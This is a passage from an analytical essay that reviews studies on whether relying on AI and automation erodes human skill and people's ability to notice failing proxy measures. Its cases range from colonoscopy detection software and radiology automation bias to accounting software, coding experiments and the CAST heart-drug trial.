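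The choice of measure may matter too. If inattentive doctors mainly miss tiny adenomas, the loss would appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian study, which excluded polyps under 5 millimetres. Missing mainly tiny adenomas would also fit with the steady detection of advanced adenomas in Poland.

The experienced Norwegians may also have paid too little attention to the software to become dependent on it. It did not raise their detection rate even while it was on, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing.

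None of the three studies is a strong test of what happens when AI takes over a job. CADe points to polyps, but the doctor still steers the camera, cleans and inspects the bowel wall, and decides what to remove. The Polish and Japanese doctors also kept doing many procedures without it. According to the argument from lost expertise, the harm should be greatest where practice almost stops, and here practice continued. The studies therefore give little reason to expect a large, lasting loss from this kind of assistance, but they are weaker evidence about systems that leave the doctor with nothing to do.

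The Polish study, which had the alarming result, has received more attention than the Japanese and Norwegian ones. Sánchez (2026) searched the literature in July and August 2026 for *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, and found direct evidence on the loss of unaided skill only in the Polish study, although the other two had already appeared.

### Reading scans when the AI is wrong

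Most doctors who have access to AI will use it most of the time, so they need to recognise when it is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people incorrect advice and counting how often they follow it.

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

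These gaps overstate the harm of bad advice because they are differences between results with bad advice and results with good advice, rather than no advice. Good advice probably helped some readers reach the right answer. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, to examine 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it.

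The readers handled false alarms much better. In 14 healthy cases where the AI had marked something suspicious, they correctly cleared 39 per cent with its help and 21 per cent without. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which six of the ten readers marked a false finding unaided but two did so with AI. The AI had given its marks in that case suspicion scores of 10 and 35 out of 100. These low scores may have reassured the readers. If so, the same trust that led them to miss cancers also kept them from raising false alarms.

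Cameras followed the readers' eyes during both rounds. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points a second with AI and 0.47 without it. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too* attributes the cancers that readers missed to this reduced search. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6 per cent, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Many readers may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

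A tool can produce this bias and still save lives. Suppose that an AI system misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and that readers then catch 39 per cent of those ten instead of 71 per cent, or about three fewer cancers. If the AI raises their sensitivity on the other 90 by more than about 3.6 percentage points, they still catch more cancers overall. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and standard reading found 5.0. The number of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds did not rise.

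People may also scrutinise a machine more closely than a colleague. Breast screening programmes often have two people read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a study from January 2026, AI replaced the first reader. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI as if it came from a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8 per cent) than with a person (85.0 per cent), because the AI raised more false alarms.

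### Diagnosis with language models

A chatbot's diagnosis takes longer to check than a marked spot on a scan, because the doctor has to work through the case independently rather than just look at the spot again. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects doctors from a chatbot's mistakes. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

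According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the errors reasoned significantly worse. The comparison group scored 84.9 per cent, 14 percentage points higher than the exposed group, according to a newsletter by Patel. The effect on participants who read the bad advice was probably larger, since nearly a third never consulted the chatbot.

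The trial shows that this course did not fully protect its graduates from bad suggestions, but it cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. As in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the comparison group received correct advice, so the gap between the groups reflects the benefit of good suggestions as well as the harm of bad ones.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 50 physicians scored 76 per cent on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Those physicians needed to be better at telling when the model was right, and more scepticism would not have helped them. Sánchez also reports an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an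 AI system or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary weakness in how people take advice.

### What experience protects against

Experience seems to protect doctors best against false alarms from AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. The AI marked an aneurysm on some scans that had none. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable without AI and 23 per cent with it. Moderately experienced readers gave that rating to 60 per cent without AI and 47 per cent with it, and very experienced readers to 63 per cent in both conditions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a radiography study from the same year, wrong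 AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points for all participants together.

The groups in the aneurysm study were very small, and the very experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong. Even so, the pattern makes sense, because a false alarm draws the radiologist's attention to a specific spot, and someone who has seen thousands of normal scans can recognise a harmless variation there.

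When the AI misses a cancer, nothing on the screen prompts the reader to check. The readers in the study by Taib and colleagues had a median of 14 years' experience, and they still caught far fewer of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. Novices might have done even worse, but the study did not include any. Experience evidently does not fully protect against this kind of error.

This weakness is more relevant to proxy failure, which usually doesn't raise an alarm either. If experienced clinicians find it hard to notice a problem in a single mammogram, they will probably find it harder to notice one in a year of hospital statistics that look good.

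The veterans in these studies also trained largely before AI was common. A radiologist who starts in 2026 may have 14 years of experience by 2040, but if she has always worked with AI markings, she may have had much less practice at searching unmarked scans. Her years of experience would then be a poor guide to how well she could avoid being misled by the AI's mistakes.

### Which skills the medical studies measured

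The colonoscopy studies measured skill at the task, and the trials with wrong advice measured skill at checking advice. None of them tested whether doctors could judge the measure itself. The endoscopists did not have to consider whether the adenoma detection rate was a good guide to their patients' health, and the radiologists had no reason to ask whether the rating scale served its purpose.

Henry and East used that judgement when they questioned the ADR. Their doubt came from a supplementary table in someone else's paper, though knowing endoscopy presumably helped them see why the table mattered. Their letter cannot show whether endoscopists who had relied on CADe for ten years would have had the same doubt.

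Researchers could test whether relying on computer-aided detection (CADe) makes doctors less able to notice when a metric fails. They could give endoscopists the records of an imaginary clinic where the adenoma detection rate rises every year because CADe finds more tiny polyps, while the number of patients who later develop cancer stays the same. They could then ask whether the clinic's care is improving, and compare the answers of doctors who have long relied on CADe with those of equally experienced doctors who have not.

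## Evidence from accounting, software and mathematics

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies still got a lot of practice, because the software only pointed to polyps and they often worked without it. A group of accountants in northern Europe got almost no practice at one of their hardest tasks, because a program did it for years before their employer got rid of the program. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and, at greater length, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

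### Accountants without their software

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps accounts for other companies. Part of the work is fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value. A company may write off an asset at one rate in its accounts and at another for tax, so its accountants have to track the difference from year to year. If they neglect this for several years, the two sets of figures no longer match, and the cause is hard to trace. The official rules give little practical guidance, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

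In 2008 AccComp introduced a specialised program for this task. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest. It produced reports that looked like the tax office's own forms, along with answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its makers updated it whenever the law changed. The program followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, but it made almost no mistakes.

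In 2015 managers replaced the old program with a general accounting system that could not do the task, so the accountants struggled to work out depreciation in spreadsheets. Before the change, they had asked for certain features in the new system, but they could not ask for everything they needed because they did not know everything the old program did. The firm decided against one "luxury feature" without realising that it allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax figures. Nobody did this by hand either, so the balance sheets were wrong.

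The accountants had therefore lost the ability to recognize that a step was needed, as well as the ability to carry it out. Someone who has forgotten how to do a calculation can look it up only if she knows it is needed.

### Reliance, complacency and lost skill

The 2023 paper explains the loss as a vicious circle. People can make a burdensome task easier by mastering it, which takes years, or by automating it, which helps immediately. AccComp's accountants automated it, and the good results made them complacent. They stopped following what the program was doing and keeping up with tax law, and they sent its reports to the tax office without examining them. As their skill faded, the task became harder for them to do or even understand, so they depended on the program more.

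A similar circle operated among the managers. AccComp had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, but managers saw no errors and so had little reason to enforce the training. One accountant recalled tuning out during the sessions because the software would handle any changes. The accountant who taught them left soon after the firm decided to drop the program, taking much of the remaining expertise.

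The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely used this function. Explanations are a popular remedy for over-reliance on AI, but this case suggests that they do little to preserve skill if people have no reason to read them.

The evidence for the circle comes from interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost the skill themselves. They mostly described the past from memory, and nobody had tested their skill before, during or after the years with the program. According to the 2018 paper, one of the accountants had never done the task by hand, which makes hers a case of never-skilling. The two papers also give different figures for how long the firm used the program, and the figure in the earlier one is more than a decade.

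### Who noticed the errors

According to the 2023 paper, the tax agency and AccComp's clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets some months after the change. Rinta-Kahila, in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, likewise writes that the firm learned of the problem after a client found errors. The 2018 paper instead says that the accountants noticed the problem, and quotes one as saying they had noticed only after a year. A client's question may have prompted them to look. Either way, the errors went unnoticed for months in work for which the accountants were legally responsible.

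If outsiders did notice first, this counts against the fourth premise, that nothing else notices as well as practised experts. But anyone could have found the problem by comparing two sets of figures that should have matched. That check is often unavailable when a measure fails, because every figure may be correct and consistent with the others. The case is therefore some evidence that outsiders can catch wrong outputs, but much weaker evidence that they can catch a bad measure.

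The head of the unit at AccComp still knew the work well, but she had not realised how little her staff knew until she asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant answered that they came from the program's report. An expert manager who sees only finished work can miss the loss of expertise among her staff.

The firm had to hire consultants from the program's maker to trace the missing differences and correct the reports. Meanwhile, the accountants worked out the program's methods from old client records, studied tax law and wrote manuals, and managers made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly recovering. The program's maker helped because it still employed people who understood the task, which might not be true if a whole profession had handed over its work.

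### Finding errors in code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help prevents people from learning a skill in the first place. They gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without help from AI.

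The engineers with the chatbot averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so at least one of those averages seems slightly wrong. The engineers with the chatbot finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

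The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Engineers without the chatbot had more practice at this because they typically ran into three errors during the task, compared with one for chatbot users. Some of these errors forced them to work out how the library handled tasks running at the same time.

This result offers some evidence for the link that the World Economic Forum's article assumed between doing a task and catching errors in it. People who did more of the task themselves were better at catching errors in the quiz that followed. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare the types of question, and the experiment concerned a new skill, not one that people had stopped using.

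Quiz scores varied widely among the engineers who had the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of these engineers and sorted most of them into six groups.

| How engineers used the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
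| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people who relied on the chatbot to find errors were the slowest and scored the lowest. They may have missed the practice that would have taught them most. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the weakest engineers may have been the ones who needed the most help.

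Some chatbot users seem to have known that they had learned less. Chatbot users rated their own learning lower than the other participants rated theirs, and some commented that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. This is evidence against the claim that people do not realise what they lose by using assistance. However, they answered after taking the quiz, which may have shown them the gaps, and engineers rarely get such a quiz at work.

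Shen and Tamkin also found it hard to stop participants from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of those told not to use it did so anyway. In the second, which had stricter warnings, 25 per cent did. The researchers then changed recruitment platforms and recorded participants' screens. An employer that scheduled practice without AI might have the same problem.

### What engineers still practise

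Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which write and run code with little human involvement, than from chatbots, which at least require users to ask questions. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (November 2026) describes a survey in which engineers reported that when they use AI they spend less time breaking problems into parts and read documentation less. They also reported making less use of the debugger, a tool for stepping through a program to find a fault, so they may be losing practice at the skill on which Shen and Tamkin's chatbot users did worst. The survey also suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant, although many people had expected it to matter more once machines wrote it.

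This supports the third premise, that AI removes practice, though it relies on engineers' self-reports. The same survey suggests that they are getting better at designing the overall structure of software and directing agents. It is still unclear whether that work exercises the same judgement as writing code.

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, found that most of them thought they learned less deeply with AI than they had through reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 interviews, AI had taken over questions about syntax, which library to use or how to implement something. Juniors still asked senior colleagues about the project's conventions, business rules and design.

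Those remaining questions concern what the software is supposed to achieve, so they are closer to judging whether a metric works. AI might therefore leave veterans more time to pass on this judgement. But a junior who has never struggled with the details may find it hard to see why a veteran's answer is right.

### Giving up sooner

People also need persistence to investigate something that looks wrong. Liu and colleagues, who found that chatbot users did worse at fractions after losing the chatbot, ran a third experiment on reading comprehension. They analysed results from 168 adults, who answered five questions with or without a chatbot and then three more without it. On the last three, the chatbot users got 76 per cent right and skipped 8 per cent, while the others got 89 per cent right and skipped 1 per cent. In the first fraction experiment, chatbot users had skipped 20 per cent and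 the others 11 per cent.

Giving up explains only part of the harm. In the reading experiment, the chatbot users' rate of correct answers was 13 percentage points lower than the other group's, and their rate of skipped questions was 7 points higher. Even if they would have answered all the extra skipped questions correctly, almost half of the gap would remain. The proportions are similar in both fraction experiments.

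Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Instant answers may make working alone feel slow and hard, and may take away the chance to discover what they can do without help. The experiments did not test either explanation. Participants also had little incentive to persist, since those in the fraction experiments knew that wrong answers would not reduce their pay. A professional whose reputation depends on the answer might try harder. The effect might also wear off within hours.

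If the effect lasts, it could weaken oversight even among people who keep their skill. An auditor who senses that a figure is wrong usually has to search through records before she can show why. If she gives up when her first search finds nothing, she will have no evidence of the error.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey that compared two kinds of AI help with ordinary mathematics practice. Some pupils practised with a chatbot that would give them the answers. Others used a tutor built on the same technology that gave hints instead. All of them then took an exam without AI.

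| Compared with ordinary practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* and other reports rightly emphasise that the guided tutor avoided the harm. But pupils who used it learned no more than those who practised in the ordinary way, even though their practice scores rose sharply.

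This is a clear case of proxy failure. Teachers normally treat practice scores as a sign of learning, but with both tools the scores rose while learning fell or stayed the same, which could happen even if every answer was marked correctly. The scores rose most with the tool that did no harm, so a teacher could not have judged the harm from the size of the increase.

Pupils who used AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. An ordinary exam revealed what they had missed. Interpreting the results took no rare intuition, but someone had to realise that practice scores were no longer enough and that pupils should take the exam without the chatbot. A school that also allowed the open chatbot in the exam might have concluded that the chatbot was a great success.

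### When help builds skill

Other studies found that help from a machine improved learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to practise mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints. Its gains did not differ significantly from those of the human-hint group, so the study does not show that ChatGPT's hints worked better than human ones. Like the guided tutor in Turkey, ChatGPT's hints left much of the work to the learner.

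Pocket calculators raised similar fears decades earlier. Hembree and Dessart's 1986 meta-analysis of 79 studies found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved average pupils' pencil-and-paper skills. In fourth grade, however, when children are about nine or ten, sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that calculators did not hinder pupils' mathematical skills, even on tests taken without calculators.

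The comparison is encouraging, but a calculator does only the arithmetic and the pupil still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can solve the whole problem. The exception for younger children also suggests that it matters whether pupils learn the basics before they start using a calculator.

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes the best contrary evidence from a workplace, a study of 5,172 customer support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. Their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. Agents with access to it resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average, and the less experienced and less skilled gained most. When the assistant was temporarily unavailable, agents who had been using it kept some of their improvement. Newer agents had also begun to communicate more like the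 best performers.

The outages tested unaided performance in a real job, which most of the classroom and laboratory studies did not. But they were brief interruptions at one firm, not a randomised test of how much skill people keep over the years. The main result also concerns the number of issues resolved per hour, which is a proxy for good service. An agent could keep her speed during an outage and still be unable to tell whether faster conversations left customers satisfied.

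Tsipursky suggests that feedback may explain the difference between the agents and the Turkish pupils. An agent who adapts a suggested reply sees how the customer responds and can apply the lesson in the next conversation, while a pupil who copies a solution skips the practice the exercise was meant to provide. The studies did not test this explanation directly, but it fits Shen and Tamkin's results, in which engineers who asked for explanations did better than those who only took the code. The third premise is therefore too broad if it means that all AI help removes useful practice.

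### The supply of future experts

Even if AI can help beginners learn, a profession still needs new people to enter it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use mostly record how existing experts apply their skills, and provide little evidence of whether newcomers are acquiring any. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper therefore does not claim that AI is already eroding learning across society.

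Hiring data provide indirect evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used American payroll records and found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) found that firms adopting generative AI employed fewer juniors than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer, not because more left.

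These studies measure employment and don't test whether young people are learning less. Those who still get jobs may learn as much as their predecessors did, and those who don't get them may learn elsewhere. The declines are also much smaller than the fall of about 85 per cent in yearly intake in the earlier illustration of a shrinking profession. If a profession's intake fell by 13 per cent and stayed at that level, its membership would eventually fall by 13 per cent too, but only after a full working lifetime. That would leave plenty of experts, provided newcomers still learned the work.

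Rinta-Kahila worries more about what newcomers learn than about how many there are. In an interview for Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), he predicted that AI would take over basic tasks that early-career staff once did, and that future programmers might not understand the foundations of coding. Shen and Tamkin's experiment makes this plausible, but it covered an hour's work with a new library, so it cannot show what someone will know after ten years in the job.

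For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from almost 60 institutions and at least five countries about AI. They argue that early-career researchers have the most at stake personally, and they want senior mathematicians and university administrators to understand and act on these researchers' concerns.

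Such a survey can show what young mathematicians think and expect, but not whether they are leaving the field or becoming less able. People who were worried about AI also had more reason to take part. A reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and was surprised that many were optimistic. But someone can expect AI to be good for mathematics and still think it will hurt her own chances of a job.

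Career expectations can fall sharply for reasons unrelated to AI. *Before the Exodus?* describes a survey of 916 young biomedical scientists soon after the United States changed its science funding in early 2025. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. Researchers would need to follow such scientists for years to learn how many actually leave and whether others replace them.

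Computers can check many proofs, so mathematics might still catch errors if it lost some of its experts. But it would still need people who can tell whether solving more problems means that anyone understands mathematics better.

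## Noticing failed measures through outcomes and trials

The argument's fourth premise is that no other way of detecting a failed measure works as well as the judgement of practised experts. Institutions could instead use complaints from the people they serve, random audits, long-run outcome data or randomised trials, none of which depends on a practitioner's feel for the work.

### Complaints and random audits

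Complaints can work quickly, as Diana Church's complaint to Tony Blair about the 48-hour target did. But someone has to notice the harm, know what caused it and be able to reach people with influence. A patient will probably feel grateful to a doctor who removes a harmless polyp, and someone who develops bowel cancer nine years after a careless colonoscopy may never connect the two. Complaints also lose their value if an institution makes the number of complaints a target, as in Christiano's example of police systems that suppress them.

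In a random audit, an institution picks cases at random and examines each one closely. If a measure has failed in 2 per cent of cases, an audit of 150 cases has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.98^150). Such an audit might take a few weeks, and it works best if nobody can prepare for it. French aviation inspectors saw good behaviour partly because crews knew what the inspectors were looking for.

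What an audit examines matters more than how many cases it covers. An auditor checking the 48-hour target could look through 150 entries in the appointment book and find nothing wrong, or telephone 150 patients and ask whether they had received the care they needed. Only the calls could have revealed the failure, and the auditor would have thought to make them only after suspecting that the records left something out. Even a well-chosen audit misses harms that take years to appear.

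### A trial of heart drugs

Some harms can't be seen in any single case, however closely someone looks. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. When hospitals introduced continuous heart monitoring in the late 1960s, doctors took these beats as a possible warning of a lethal rhythm and gave drugs to suppress them. They did so for two decades without empirical evidence that it helped, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, a review of research on the extra beats. Doctors were using a reduction in extra beats as a proxy for a lower risk of death.

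The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that proxy. It began enrolling at 27 centres in June 1987 and aimed to enrol 4,400 patients, according to Veeva's trial-register entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none.

Before the main phase, every patient tried up to three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, while a portable recorder counted the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, one of the drugs had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75 per cent. Only these patients entered the main phase, where they were randomly assigned to the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. Neither they nor their doctors knew which they received. Because a drug had already improved the proxy in every one of these patients, comparing the two groups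 showed whether improving it also kept people alive.

It did the opposite. *Preliminary report* (1989), which published the first results, covers an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients who took encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 who took a placebo (3.0 per cent). The relative risk of death was 2.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989, less than two years after enrolment began. They continued to test moricizine but stopped that too in August 1991 because of excess deaths.

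A later count, in Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, divides the deaths by cause.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, the danger doctors had hoped to prevent. There was also little warning before patients died, since fainting, heart failure, angina and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had caused the deaths.

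### Why experience did not reveal the harm

The results shocked specialists. Pratt and Moye called them "especially surprising" in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* because these patients had started with only a moderate risk of dying from arrhythmia.

The cardiologists could hardly have corrected their belief through experience. At the rates in CAST, an average of about 0.6 of every 20 such patients would die over ten months without the drugs, and about 1.5 with them. Roughly one in five cardiologists who treated 20 patients would see no deaths. Any death would look like the result of the heart disease that had prompted the treatment, and the recordings would keep showing fewer extra beats. By Kahneman and Klein's test, these are poor conditions for developing reliable intuition.

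CAST is therefore strong evidence against the fourth premise as a general claim. Skilled practitioners missed a lethal proxy failure for years, until a comparison of death counts revealed it. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should stop using treatment strategies that aim only to suppress these arrhythmias.

However, the trial provided evidence only about the kinds of patients it included. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the warning against flecainide for people who have had a heart attack and whose hearts pump weakly, but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to kinds of heart disease that CAST had not studied. Deciding how far a result applies requires knowing how patients differ, which the death counts do not show.

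### How the adenoma detection rate earned trust

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) has a much better record as a proxy than the extra heartbeats, but it too came into use before anyone had tested it thoroughly. Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* that American medical societies had set targets of 25 per cent for male patients and 15 per cent for female patients, although data to validate those thresholds were lacking. An earlier Polish study, which NEJM Clinician summarises, included more than 45,000 patients and 186 endoscopists, but only 42 of the patients had developed cancer after their colonoscopy.

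Corley and colleagues had far more data, from 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 gastroenterologists at an American health organisation between 1998 and 2010. They used cancer registries to identify 712 patients who were diagnosed with bowel cancer between six months and ten years after their colonoscopy. The doctors' ADRs ranged from 7.4 to 52.5 per cent. Patients whose doctors were in the top fifth for ADR had about half the cancer risk of those whose doctors were in the bottom fifth. Each additional percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of cancer and a 5 per cent lower risk of fatal cancer.

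It is less clear whether the benefit continues at high rates. Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues (2024), in *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*, followed 485,615 patients of 789 Polish doctors for a median of ten years. Among doctors who started with an ADR below 26 per cent, the patients of those who improved had fewer later cancers (31.8 per 100,000 people a year, against 40.7 for patients of those who did not). Among doctors who started above 26 per cent, improvement made no clear difference (23.4 against 22.5), though the confidence interval included a fall in cancers of more than a quarter.

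In *Adenoma detection and subsequent colorectal cancer risk*, Frazzoni, Antonelli and colleagues (2025) pooled five studies and found that adenoma detection rates above 34 per cent gave little added protection against colorectal cancer. However, *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* cites newer data from the organisation that Corley and colleagues studied, in which protection continued to increase at rates above 40 per cent.

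Collecting long-run outcome data of this kind requires a reliable registry, hundreds of thousands of patients and a decade or more of follow-up. The data also describe how the proxy was related in the past to the outcome it stands for, so if a new technology changes what produces a high ADR, they cannot show whether a high ADR still means fewer cancers.

### More adenomas, mostly tiny ones

A patient counts once towards the adenoma detection rate (ADR) whether the endoscopist finds one adenoma or five, and whether the largest is 3 millimetres across or 20. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software could therefore raise the ADR considerably even if it only found one tiny adenoma in patients who would otherwise have had none recorded.

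Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, report pooled results from 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. In the table, "advanced" growths are the more dangerous ones, and non-neoplastic polyps are growths that are not precancerous.

| Share of patients with at least one | Without CADe | With CADe |
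|---|---|---|
| Adenoma (the ADR) | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Advanced adenoma or advanced serrated growth | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Non-neoplastic polyp | 28.8% | 34.0% |

*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 1,058 people in which endoscopists found 102 more adenomas with computer-aided detection (CADe) than without it, 83 of them smaller than 5 millimetres. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 28 trials in which endoscopists using AI removed 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. Each unnecessary removal adds laboratory work and a small risk of injury.

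The evidence on advanced growths depends partly on how researchers count them. In the pooled trials, the share of patients with at least one rose slightly, and the confidence interval for the relative risk (1.02 to 1.32) just excludes no effect. But the average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy went from 0.12 to 0.13, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, discuss two large trials of AI software in people whose stool tests had shown traces of blood, a sign that dangerous growths are more likely. In neither trial did endoscopists find more advanced growths with the software, although they did find more small ones. Puig and Pellisé think the software may add little when endoscopists already find most of the dangerous growths.

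The ADR can also miss a benefit. In a trial of 1,399 people, summarised in a conference abstract in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, the ADR was almost the same with CADe (54.7 per cent) as without it (53.9 per cent). But endoscopists found sessile serrated lesions in 9.0 per cent of patients with CADe and 6.0 per cent without it. These flat growths are hard to see and can become cancer, but they do not count towards the ADR because they are not adenomas.

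### Why nobody has counted the cancers yet

By September 2026, no randomised trial had shown that CADe reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. Most trials compared what endoscopists found during the procedure.

Researchers have instead estimated the effect by simulating 100,000 people in their sixties. The simulation predicts that over ten years CADe would reduce bowel cancers from 82 to 71 per 10,000 people and deaths from 15 to 13. Another 635 people per 10,000 would need follow-up colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. The estimates are very uncertain, and the interval for cancers runs from 35 fewer to 17 more.

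More seriously, the simulation cannot test whether the ADR is still a good proxy when CADe raises it. It assumes that the relation between ADR and later cancer found in an observational study of doctors still holds at the higher ADR that CADe produces. If CADe has weakened that relation, the simulation's results would not show it. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 review, describes simulations as the preferred way to estimate long-term effects because trials would be slow and prohibitively expensive. Simulations are useful for weighing costs and burdens, but they cannot replace outcome data when the proxy is in doubt.

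If the simulation is right about the fall from 82 to 71 cancers, a trial would need about 98,000 people in each group for ten years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is more than six times as many people as in all 44 existing trials together. The standard sample-size formula used for this estimate gives about 360 people in each group for a difference in deaths as large as the one in CAST. CAST could reveal a failed proxy quickly because the harm was common and severe and appeared soon.

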